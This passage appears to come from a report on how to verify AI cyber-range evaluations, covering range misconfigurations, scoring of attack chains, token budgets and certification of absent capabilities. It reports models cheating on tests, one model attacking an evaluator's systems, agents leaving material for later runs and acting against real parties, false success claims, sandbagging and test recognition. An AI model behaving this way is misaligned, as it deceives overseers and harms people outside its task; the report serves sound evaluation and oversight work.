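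AISI treated the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", which seems right, since it had set out to test a hardened boundary and didn't have one. One could argue for a less strict view, because real companies misconfigure routers too, and a model that gets in through such an error has done what a real attacker would do. This argument has some merit, as Help Net Security's quotation from the technical report suggests that the models had to exploit the error and did not simply find the internal servers open. But the result would then apply only to companies with that error, and nobody knows how common it is.

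The error also weakens the lesson that many people drew from AISI's failed prediction. AISI had predicted that no 2026 model would solve the range as designed, with an attack from outside. The models solved an easier version. The prediction may well have been too cautious, since AISI had been revising its forecasts upwards all year, but this test can't show that it was.

The comparison between models holds up better. If Sol ran on the same misconfigured network, it had the same advantage and still failed.

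A planted path would probably have exposed the mistake sooner. On The Last Ones, if a model reached the final objective without completing the early steps, someone would notice the gap and investigate. Zero Energy had no list of steps to compare with a run. The NCSC's review could easily have missed the error too, because engineers can depart from a sound design when they set up the machines.

Evaluators can catch this kind of error with fairly little work. Before the first run, an engineer can try to contact every other machine from the model's starting machine and compare the results with the design. The check should include deliberate attempts to get around the boundary, since ordinary connections might fail even when the boundary has a fault. It would not find every weakness, and the range needs some weaknesses for the test to work, but it would check where the attack begins, which the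 whole claim depends on.

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, as Mathur reports. This would split the attack chain in two:

P(full attack) = P(the model gets in) × P(it reaches the objective, given that it is in).

The first version of Zero Energy measured something close to the last factor, and both Astra models succeeded in every finished run. It did not measure P(the model gets in), so the probability of a full attack could be anywhere from nearly zero to nearly one.

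Two starting positions would also restore some of the information that the list of steps provides. If a model succeeds from inside and fails from outside, the evaluator knows that a route exists from inside the network to the target and that the difficulty is getting in. However, stronger isolation will make the new version a different network, so a lower completion rate from inside would not mean that models had got worse. AISI would need to run at least one Astra model on both versions to see how much harder the new one is.

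### Missing protections and old patches

The word "hardened" also needs qualifying because AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which makes stored login secrets harder to steal. These protections did not work well in the range, where virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. Intruders spend much of the middle of an attack chain collecting credentials, so turning the protections off could have made the network considerably easier to attack. AISI could check this by running a few more tests on equipment that supports the protections.

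The systems also had only the security updates available before September 2026, so the network was more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Many real companies are further behind, but the delay matters for the claim that the models discovered something new, because a model might have independently found a flaw that the software's maker had already fixed. That would still be impressive, especially without internet access, but a fully updated company would be safe from it. An evaluator can test this by installing the latest updates and checking whether the model's route still works.

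The Jakarta Post reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the models' performance on the network they faced, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper should only improve the results. But it is too strong for the network AISI meant to build, since the router error, missing protections and old updates all made the range easier than intended, and their effect could be larger than that of a better scaffold. Constantin reports that AISI also sees the results as support for OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, a judgement that depends partly on how hardened the target really was.

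### FrontierCyber and real targets

Irregular avoids some of these difficulties by using products that people already run. Each FrontierCyber task gives the model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a security objective that the evaluator can verify. Irregular doesn't plant a weakness or prescribe a route. Some tasks may require a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known weakness in a realistic setup.

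Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 of these tasks and compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the benchmark. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels did not predict the results very well. Sol did slightly better on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. This is partly because the tasks have no planted attack path. The builders of a planted range can time a human on the known route, but Irregular has to predict how hard it will be to find a weakness that perhaps nobody has found yet. Astra's improvement within each group is therefore more informative than the difference between groups, and it would be wrong to say Astra has "reached Hard level".

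The zero for Elite tasks is based on a fairly small group. If the percentages are shares of tasks solved, Sol solved no more than about 17 percent of any group, so its 34 successes require at least about 195 tasks outside the Elite group. That leaves roughly 30 Elite tasks at most. Some of them might also be impossible, since a product may have no weakness that would let an attacker achieve the objective. For the same reason, nobody knows what a perfect attacker would score, so Astra's overall score of 38 percent does not mean that it found 38 percent of what such an attacker would have found.

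The tasks Astra solved are unusually good evidence that it can discover vulnerabilities. It found a zero-day in a widely used open-source database and used it to run its own code on the server. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the newest release at the time, so updating the database would not have removed it. Astra also found a way for an app on an up-to-date mobile device to change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

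A third case also shows why "solved" needs a definition. Astra found a flaw in a component of a common browser and used it to run code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. Against the normal browser, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. Irregular states this, but a reader who saw only the score might think the browser was fully compromised. Irregular's conclusion that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets probably reflects cases like this one.

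The harder tests also separated the two models better. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved two and a half times as many tasks as Sol. On Irregular's short, well-defined tasks in network attack simulation, Astra's average success rate was 100 percent and Sol's was 94 percent.

FrontierCyber does not test a whole attack chain, however. At the pump company, a zero-day in the database might give the attacker one server, but they would still have to move from there to the research network. Irregular tests longer operations with CyScenarioBench, where Astra averaged 59 percent against Sol's 27 percent and completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. But Irregular builds those scenarios around past incidents. Zero Energy falls between FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench, since it runs real Windows systems in an invented company and requires the model to get through several layers of protection.

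Claims of discovery are easier to verify when the flaws are in real products. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the affected parties, and the maker of the database can confirm that the flaw exists and was previously unknown. The maker did not build the test and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the result. To verify a discovery in Zero Energy, an outsider would need access to the range itself.

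The public has to wait for that confirmation because Irregular withholds the technical details while people still run the vulnerable versions. Fixing the flaws also changes the tasks. A later model tested on the updated software would face a harder benchmark than Astra did, while one tested on the old version might have had access to published descriptions of the flaws. Irregular would need to keep the old version for comparison with Astra and use an updated one to measure what the new model can do against current software.

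## Scoring a run: what counts as a completed attack chain

"Solved" has meant different things on different ranges. On Zero Energy, a model had to submit a stored secret. *AgentCyberRange* checks for evidence on each machine, and results for The Last Ones often include the number of steps completed. Suppose a model attacking the pump company says it has copied the pump designs. The evaluator could ask for a value found only in the design files, inspect the research server, count the steps the model completed, or read the log of its actions. These methods can give different results for the same run.

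### What each kind of evidence proves

A secret value, like the flag in a hacking puzzle, is the easiest evidence to check. If the engineers hide a random string in the design files and the model submits that string, this proves that the model obtained it. It proves that the model reached the design files only if the string is stored nowhere else.

CAISI found that agents had obtained the solution to a Cybench puzzle from a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident. All 14 models in CAISI's review also tried to guess the flag on at least one of the 40 puzzles, for example by combining words from the task description, but no guess succeeded. An evaluator can prevent both problems with fairly little effort by generating a new, long random value for every run and having a program search the range for stray copies before the model starts.

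Checking the state of the machines shows what the model changed, but not how. In CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a particular known vulnerability and prove it by causing a specified effect on a server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. A program checks for that effect. On CAISI's version of the test, several models caused the effect without using the vulnerability. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, overloaded a server until it stopped responding. The program correctly detected that the server was down, but this did not show that GPT-4o could exploit the vulnerability.

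*AgentCyberRange* reduces this problem on its websites by combining methods. For some weaknesses, its software checks whether the attack can read a random string from the database, then compares the weakness's location with the researchers' list. On the internal networks, it looks for markers on each machine, some accessible to any user and others only to an administrator, so it can tell partial control from full control.

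The timing of the check also matters because some of these machines restart during a run. A check at the end would miss a takeover if the model had since lost control of the machine, whereas continuous checking would record it.

Step counts give credit for partial progress, but each step needs its own secret value or state check, with the same weaknesses. AISI reports how many steps a model "completed" on The Last Ones, while NIST reports which step it "reached". These numbers are the same if the model has to follow the route in order, but they can differ if it can skip steps. For example, a model that completes steps 1 to 8 and then step 20 has reached step 20 but completed only nine steps.

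Reading the logs is the only way to find out how a model got its result. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. The review found refusals and faults in tool use, which would look like a lack of skill in a simple score.

People can't closely read that much text. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, AI models searched the transcripts using a list of known ways to cheat on each test, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the AI reviewers were more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution. Evaluators can provide one for The Last Ones but not for Zero Energy, which has no intended solution, so logs are hardest to review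 on the ranges where the model's route is least predictable.

The model's written reasoning in the logs can also mislead a reader. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. The reader has to check what the model did, including the commands it ran and the machines it contacted.

A run should count as a completion only if a secret value or state check shows that the chain was completed and a review of the log confirms it. Step counts are best kept separate, because they can suggest quite a different level of capability from the completion rate.

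### The arithmetic of 32 steps

The earlier estimate of p³² for a 32-step range assumed that a model passes each step with the same probability p, independently of the rest. If a run ends at the first failed step, the model passes step k with probability pᵏ, because it must also have passed every earlier step. The mean number of steps it passes is then

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p).

| Reliability per step | Completion rate | Mean steps passed |
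|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

A small gain in per-step reliability greatly raises the completion rate of a long chain. A model that improves from 95 to 99 percent makes a fifth as many errors per step, and its completion rate almost quadruples.

The published results for The Last Ones don't fit this model well. Mythos Preview's mean of 22 steps is higher than the 18 that the table gives for its 30 percent completion rate. Kimi K3 completed 1 run in 10, which corresponds to a mean of about 12 steps, but NIST reports 17. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which corresponds to a completion rate of about 21 percent, yet it completed none of its ten runs. At that rate, all ten runs would fail about 9 percent of the time by chance, so no single case is strong evidence. But all three AI models got further than their completion rates suggest,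 as one would expect if the hardest steps come fairly late.

### Why a few hard steps matter so much

A model that always passes 31 of the 32 steps and passes the remaining one in 30 percent of runs has a completion rate of 30 percent, wherever the hard step is. But the mean number of steps it completes depends on that step's position. If the hard step is number 5, seven runs in ten end after four steps, and the mean is 12.4. If it is number 23, those runs end after 22 steps, and the mean is 25.

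A single hard step at number 19 would give a mean of 22.2, close to Mythos Preview's result. Many other arrangements would also fit, so the match doesn't show where the obstacle is.

The completion rate measures how often an attacker would get the pump company's designs. The mean step count measures how much of the route the attacker covers on average, which is more useful for comparing weaker models or deciding where to put defences. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 have similar mean step counts, at 17 and 16, but only Kimi K3 completed a run. Its nine failed runs averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6's mean, so its lead comes entirely from the one completed run.

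Partial credit can hide an even larger gap. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far models get in developing attacks on 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser component. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

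The steps aren't independent either. A password found early may help with several later steps, and a mistaken idea of the network's layout may make them all fail. A model can also retry a failed step. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success and the model has time for five independent attempts, it passes the step 97 percent of the time. Its chance of passing a step therefore depends partly on how long the evaluator lets it run.

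Evaluators can avoid these assumptions by publishing, for each step, how many runs reached it and how many of those passed it. If models must take the steps in order, multiplying the pass rates for each step gives the exact completion rate, even if the steps are unequal and depend on each other. The figures would also show where models get stuck, which neither the mean nor the completion rate does.

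### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

These calculations assume that the evaluator knows which runs succeeded. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from the same set of runs. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The tasks involved software work and did not use a cyber range, but the scoring problem is the same.

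METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
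| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Each rule depends on a different assumption about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it would have failed, and counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

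METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, which makes the highest figure hard to believe.

A completion rate would change less, because it depends less on the longest tasks. Suppose a model completes 4 of 10 runs properly, reaches the objective by cheating in 3 and fails in 3. Its rate is 40 percent if the cheated runs count as failures, 57 percent if they are excluded and 70 percent if they count as successes. These differences are still large enough to change the model's rank.

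Counting cheating as failure is the best default for a range, because the result then includes only what the model demonstrably did. But it can make a dangerous model look safe if the model cheated on a range it could have completed properly. Where possible, the evaluator should close the loophole and rerun the test, and in the meantime publish the number of affected runs.

Evaluators also need to share a definition of cheating if their scores are to be comparable. CAISI's *Background* to its work on cheating defines it as going against the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a written rule. AISI defines it as a shortcut that goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. CAISI's definition covers a shortcut inside the target network that the engineers overlooked, but AISI's arguably does not. Evaluators therefore need to agree, before the first run, on which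 machines belong to the target, where the model starts, what it may use and what the objective is.

### Unplanned routes

At the pump company, a model might ignore the file server and reach the research network through a printer that the engineers had forgotten to secure. Under CAISI's new instructions for CVE-Bench, the equivalent would be a failure, because the model must use the vulnerability named in the task. This makes sense for a test of one vulnerability, but a range is supposed to show whether a model can reach the objective, and a real attacker wouldn't care which route the engineers had expected.

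A workable rule is to count a run that reaches the goal by an unplanned route as completed if the model started at the intended point, attacked only the target's machines and broke no written rule. The evaluator should label the route as unplanned and leave the run out of the step counts. If many runs use the same shortcut, readers can see from the labels that the completion rate no longer describes the 32-step route.

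If a fault gives every model a better start, as the router error did in Zero Energy, the evaluator should still count the completions but report them separately from runs made after the repair.

### Attacks on the test equipment

A model can also attack the system that runs the test. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations, sometimes by attacking the machine the model was running on or by probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt caused no damage and leaked no information.

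Breaking into an evaluator's systems doesn't show whether the model can get through the pump company's network, though it may take skill. A run should therefore count as a failure if its success depended on anything the model obtained outside the target. If the model attacked the evaluator's systems, gained nothing and then completed the range by permitted means, the run should count as completed, and the evaluator should report the attempt alongside the result. This is more lenient than failing every run that includes an attempt to cheat, but it keeps valid evidence of capability. If the evaluator can't tell from the logs whether the outside attack helped, it should record a failure.

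Runs on an impossible task should not count, because even a perfect attacker would have failed. AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI is adding checks to confirm that models can solve its tasks by the intended route. On a range with no planted path, the evaluator can only check that the machines and the scoring work.

### Traces of earlier runs

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND saw one model use progress that another model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Its result was therefore partly the other model's work. On a range, such a head start could make an average model appear to complete the whole chain.

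Restoring every machine between runs usually prevents this, but not if models can reach the internet. During AISI's cyber-range tests in July 2026, one agent left accounts and other material on a public website with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the range would not have removed them because they were outside it.

Before every run, evaluators should compare each machine with a saved clean copy and make sure that runs cannot share storage, accounts or an online workspace. If they later find that any runs began with traces of earlier ones, they should cancel all of those runs, successful or not, and replace each with a clean one. Cancelling only the successes would lower the completion rate. Counting those successes as failures would also be unfair, because a model that finds access left open in the target network has not necessarily broken any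 rule.

The head start is realistic because a company may not have fully cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. An evaluator who wants to test that situation can leave the same traces for every model and report those results separately.

### False reports of success

A model's statement that it succeeded should never count as evidence. A model may say it has the pump designs when it has only a file with a similar name, and the score should be the same whether it is mistaken or making the claim up. *AgentCyberRange* therefore checks reported successes against what happened on the machines. Asking the model afterwards is not much help. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time.

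False reports can also lower a score. In *AgentCyberRange*, a system can stop as soon as it judges that it has finished, so a mistake may end a run with time left. Another evaluator might reject the wrong answer and let the model continue, giving the same model a better chance of finishing.

Both evaluators should therefore allow the same number of submissions and give the same reply to a wrong one. Three submissions per objective would be reasonable, with the reply "incorrect" and no further hint. This lets a model recover from a mistake but gives it almost no chance of guessing a long random value.

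## Test conditions: model version, safeguards, tools and token budget

The number of submissions is one of many conditions that can change the same model's score. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. That figure applied to one saved version of the model, in one scaffold, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Two evaluators who report different completion rates for the same model name may therefore both be right.

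### Model version and safeguards

AISI pointed out, based on the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new release. An evaluator should record the exact identifier of the version it tested and the dates of access, and the developer should state whether customers get the same version. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can check that the versions match by comparing digital fingerprints of the files. With a closed model, outsiders have to rely on the developer's statement, though the evaluator can rerun a few short tasks at the end of the test to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

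The same checkpoint can also run at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes to itself before it acts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models on seven benchmarks, using high effort settings for all of them in the main experiment. Lower settings would probably have reduced some scores, so the effort setting belongs in the record too.

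Safeguards need a fuller description than "on" or "off". In the Kimi K3 comparison, for example, NIST lists only system-level safeguards (the filters and monitors around a model) as switched off. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, and switching off the filters doesn't undo that training. Booz Allen found that OpenAI's general model refused a task that required stealth, while a version tuned for cyber work carried it out.

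If the general model had scored zero on that task, the score would have reflected its refusal, not its skill. The evaluator should therefore list the safeguards it switched off and count the runs in which the model refused. A refused run gives no information about skill in a capability test, but it is a valid result when testing the released product.

### Scaffold and tools

For The Last Ones, AISI used a simple, common type of scaffold called ReAct, according to McFadyen and colleagues. The model writes out its reasoning about what to do, issues a command, reads the result and repeats the cycle. It also had a standard collection of security-testing tools and some others.

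A long run produces far more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold also has to manage the model's memory. AISI's scaffold uses compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of the run and the summary replaces the original text. If the summary leaves out a password the model found early on, the model may fail a later step it had the skill to pass.

Booz Allen argues that evaluators should test a model together with its scaffold, tools and degree of autonomy. Its Cyber Weapon Index ranked 18 models without a scaffold. Each model controlled an attacking machine and issued one command at a time. The index averages a score for finding software vulnerabilities and a score for progress along an attack chain. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. Yet Booz Allen reports that Claude Sonnet rivalled Mythos when given an attack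 scaffold.

If this is right, a ranking of bare models is a poor guide to which of them an attacker could use. But Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells cyber services and its report urges the United States to build up AI-enabled attack and defence. It has also since added tests that supersede parts of the ranking. AISI gained nearly 10 percentage points from two weeks of scaffold work, which supports the direction of the claim but not its size.

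An independent evaluator could check the claim by running both models with and without the scaffold on the same range. Including the stronger model with the scaffold is important because that model might gain just as much. Ten runs of each combination would make 40 runs, which would cost about $3,400 at AISI's figure of $85 for a long run with Claude Opus.

An evaluator comparing models should use the same scaffold for all of them. If it wants to find out how dangerous a single model is, it should use the best scaffold it can build for that model.

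### What a token budget buys

A model writes only a small share of the tokens in a 100-million-token budget and reads the rest. McFadyen and colleagues count everything a model reads and writes, including its reasoning, and a model normally rereads the history of the run before each action. If that history averages 100,000 tokens, each action uses at least that many, and the budget allows about 1,000 actions. A budget of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI uses for some of its shorter tasks, would allow about 25 actions with the same average history.

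AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, shows how success grows with the budget. AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks with unusually generous limits, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so every doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If S(B₀) is the success rate at a starting budget B₀ and c is the gain per doubling, then

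S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + c × log₂(B / B₀).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so c, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points. If the same trend continued, 60 percent success would take about 2.4 billion tokens. The trend has to flatten eventually, since no model can exceed 100 percent, but it shows why further gains on hard tasks take so many more tokens.

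A fixed token budget can cut off runs that would have succeeded, starting with those on the hardest tasks. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. The effect was larger on The Last Ones, a range that no model could complete with a budget below 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have reported a completion rate of zero for every model, even after ten runs, which together use as many tokens as one run of 100 million.

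AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly with human working time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. If a one-hour task took 3 million tokens, a 20-hour task such as The Last Ones would take between about 24 and 60 million. This estimate fits the 30-million minimum, although AISI warns that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

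Fixed budgets also make the gap between newer and older models look smaller, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The best models could complete cyber tasks of about two hours with 80 percent reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. The trend in task length over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget.

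AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap for some measurements, to keep results comparable over time. This is defensible as long as nobody mistakes the result for the most the model can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI reports that without the cap the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so the cap caused its failures on that task.

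### When more tokens stop helping

In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens and expected it to improve further with more. In May, with results from the newer checkpoint, AISI still thought larger budgets would probably help. McFadyen and colleagues also used the newer checkpoint, but found that its progress levelled off before the limit, at a high average but short of full completion.

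Under the study's strict definition, performance has levelled off only if progress between half the budget and the full budget corresponds to less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With five runs of 32 steps, one extra step in a single run would raise the average by 0.6 points over that doubling, or about 2 points per tenfold increase. The results met the definition, so no run gained even one step between 50 and 100 million tokens. The unfinished runs were evidently stuck, and a fresh start might have helped them more than a longer run. But with only five runs, one late success would have changed the finding.

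A flat curve therefore shows only that more tokens no longer help with that scaffold and way of working, and the model may not have reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues make the same point about their own flat curves, since they tested only one type of scaffold.

An evaluator can choose a token budget by calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In an invented example, runs with a small budget cost $20 on average and succeed 5 percent of the time, so each success costs $400. With a larger budget, runs cost $85 and succeed 30 percent of the time, so each success costs about $283. Doubling the cost per run to $170 raises the success rate only to 35 percent, so each success costs about $486. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in cost per success on their difficult tasks. An attacker can succeed most cheaply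 at the budget with the lowest cost per success, but a government that worries about wealthy attackers should also test much larger budgets.

In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) suggests that one number is enough, given a reasonable budget, if extra spending hardly changes the score. If the score keeps rising with spending, the metric has to take the spending into account. The evaluator can do this on a range by publishing the completion rate at several budgets, for example 10, 30, 50 and 100 million tokens. This requires no extra runs, because the log of each long run shows how many tokens the model had used when it completed the range.

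Results under a time limit are harder to compare than results under a token limit, because they depend partly on how quickly the developer's servers respond. A model that can complete a range in time might fail to do so when the servers are busy. The evaluator should set the time limit high enough that the token budget runs out first, and report which limit ended each failed run.

### Internet access, hints and human help

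With internet access, a model can download tools and read manuals as a human attacker would, but it can also look up a solution. Without access, it may fail because it lacks a tool that any attacker could get. AISI switched internet access off for Zero Energy. Earlier, in July 2026, it had left access on for 122 runs with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default. An evaluator can instead copy the necessary tools and manuals into the range beforehand, which keeps most of the benefit of access, and list them in the report.

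Hints can come from the wording of the task or from what the model has at the start. Booz Allen tested 18 models both with a stolen employee login and without one. Four gained full control of the network, but only Mythos did so without the login. A summary of these tests could therefore fairly say that one model can complete the attack chain or that four can, depending on whether success with the login counts.

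In some of AISI's July runs, a misconfigured prompt misled the agent into treating the task as unsolvable without going beyond the intended scope. A model that gave up at that point would have been following its instructions. Evaluators should therefore record the exact prompt and show it to a second evaluator, even if the public can't see it.

Human help includes restarting a stuck run or telling the model that it is on the wrong machine, as well as giving advice about the attack. All of these contribute to the result, so the evaluator should report the number of interventions, even if it is zero, and give a separate completion rate for assisted runs.

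### What a failed run shows

Once the evaluator has ruled out cheating and outside help, a completed run is good evidence that the model can do the task under the stated conditions. A failed run may mean that the model lacks the skill, but the model may also have run out of tokens, lost important information in a summary, refused the task, or encountered a broken server.

Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out the model's best performance, is probably the most common problem. AISI warns that a pass rate alone does not show whether engineers could get the model to solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would help. A failure is hardly evidence of a lack of skill if the logs show that the model was still completing steps when it hit its token limit. It is much better evidence if the model used its last 50 million tokens repeating attempts that could not work.

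A model may also recognise that it is in a test. AISI reported in April 2026 that it had placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model could recognise a cyber range more easily, for instance if the pump company's employees had never emailed each other.

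It is unclear whether such recognition would raise or lower the score. A model that thinks the network is fictional might attack more boldly than it would against a real company, or it might hold back because it expects the result to have consequences. After the July incident, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and its analysis was mixed. Evaluators should report any passages in the logs where a model discusses being tested, but their absence does not show that the model was unaware, since models often act without writing down their reasons.

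Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a more serious problem for a verifier because it looks like ordinary failure. A model might sandbag if it had learned in training that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to restrictions. In late 2025, AISI published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. It used an auditing game, in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it.

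The cyber results so far give little reason to suspect widespread sandbagging. AISI found attempts to cheat in every model it checked, which would be strange behaviour for a model that was trying to fail. However, this argument applies only to the runs in which a model tried to cheat, and a future model could behave differently.

An evaluator can look for inconsistencies, such as a model that solves hard puzzles but fails at an easy step that needs the same skill. With the developer's help, the evaluator can also train the model further on similar tasks. A large improvement after very little training would suggest that the model already had the skill, although it could also mean that the original scaffold or prompt was poor. The first score was too low in either case, so the distinction hardly matters to a verifier.

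### "A floor, not a ceiling"

AISI's phrase for the Zero Energy findings reflects a general idea from its work on token budgets. If a score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound on the model's capability. In terms of completion rates,

measured completion rate ≤ best completion rate that an attacker could arrange.

Apart from luck in a small number of runs, this holds only for the conditions that an attacker controls, such as the scaffold and the budget. The Zero Energy runs had no security team or model safeguards, but an attacker can't remove a real company's security team and may not be able to get around the safeguards. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do on that network, but not on how often attackers would succeed against real companies.

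The lack of a ceiling makes it hard to certify that a capability is absent. If a verifier had certified in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, the newer checkpoint's results would have contradicted the certificate a month later.

In 2024, AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, the part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context) meant to show that the system has no offensive cyber capabilities. For a cyber range, such an argument would need proof that a working route through the range exists, preferably from a person who completed it shortly before the test. It would also need enough runs to make chance an unlikely explanation for the system's failures.

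The token budget should be larger than a plausible attacker would use, and the completion rate and step counts should have stopped rising well before the limit. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for this purpose. Shorter tests can't replace the long runs yet. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, while the full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. But the paper also finds that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve, and a certificate of absence has to rule out those unpredicted successes.

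The verifier would also need evidence of serious elicitation. More than one team should try to improve the scaffold, and at least one should benefit from succeeding. AISI offered a bounty for new agent scaffolds in 2024, and a verifier could do the same for a model it expects to certify. Someone would then have to check the logs of failed runs for refusals, faults and signs of sandbagging.

Hints can provide a safety margin. If a model fails even after the evaluator has described the whole route, it is very unlikely to complete the range without that help. A verifier should be much more reluctant to certify a model that succeeds with hints but fails without them, because it lacks only the ability to find the route, which a better scaffold or a human helper might supply.

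Even with all this evidence, the certificate should be narrow. It could state that a particular checkpoint, with its safeguards off, did not complete a particular range for less than $1,000 per run with any scaffold tried by a given date. A new checkpoint or a much better scaffold would require a new test.

### A reporting form

Evaluators often don't report the conditions that such a certificate would need. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Of these, 69 percent gave no token budget, 77 percent gave no time limit, and 56 percent did not give the number of independent attempts the model had at each task. The count did not include cyber evaluations, which may report these conditions more or less often.

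The form below describes AISI's April 2026 test of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. "Missing" means that AISI's announcement does not contain the information. The announcement refers readers to a separate paper for details of the range. McFadyen and colleagues later filled some of the gaps by describing the general set-up for the range.

Given these gaps, safeguards, time limits or a weak scaffold could explain some of the seven failed runs. They could only have held the model back, so they cast no doubt on the three completed runs. Hints, internet access or human help could have made those three easier to complete.

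| Condition | What AISI reported | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier checkpoint than the one in the May results | Identifier missing |
| Reasoning effort | – | Missing |
| Cyber safeguards | – | Missing, including any count of refusals |
| Scaffold and tools | ReAct-style agent with security-testing tools and compaction, according to McFadyen and colleagues | Missing from the announcement |
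| Token budget | 100 million per run, with the model still improving at the limit | Which tokens count is missing |
| Time and turn limits | – | Missing |
| Internet access | – | Missing |
| Starting position | Network access already gained | Exact access missing |
| Prompt and hints | AISI explicitly directed the model to attack | Wording missing |
| Feedback during the run | The model learned whether it had finished but got no signals about partial progress, according to McFadyen and colleagues | Missing from the announcement |
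| Human help | AISI describes the attacks as autonomous | Number of interventions and restarts missing |
| Runs | 10 runs, 3 completed, mean of 22 steps out of 32 | Number of excluded runs missing |
| Log review | AISI later wrote that it reviews logs by hand for all its published capability evaluations | Findings for these runs missing |

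## Repeated runs and the uncertainty of a completion rate

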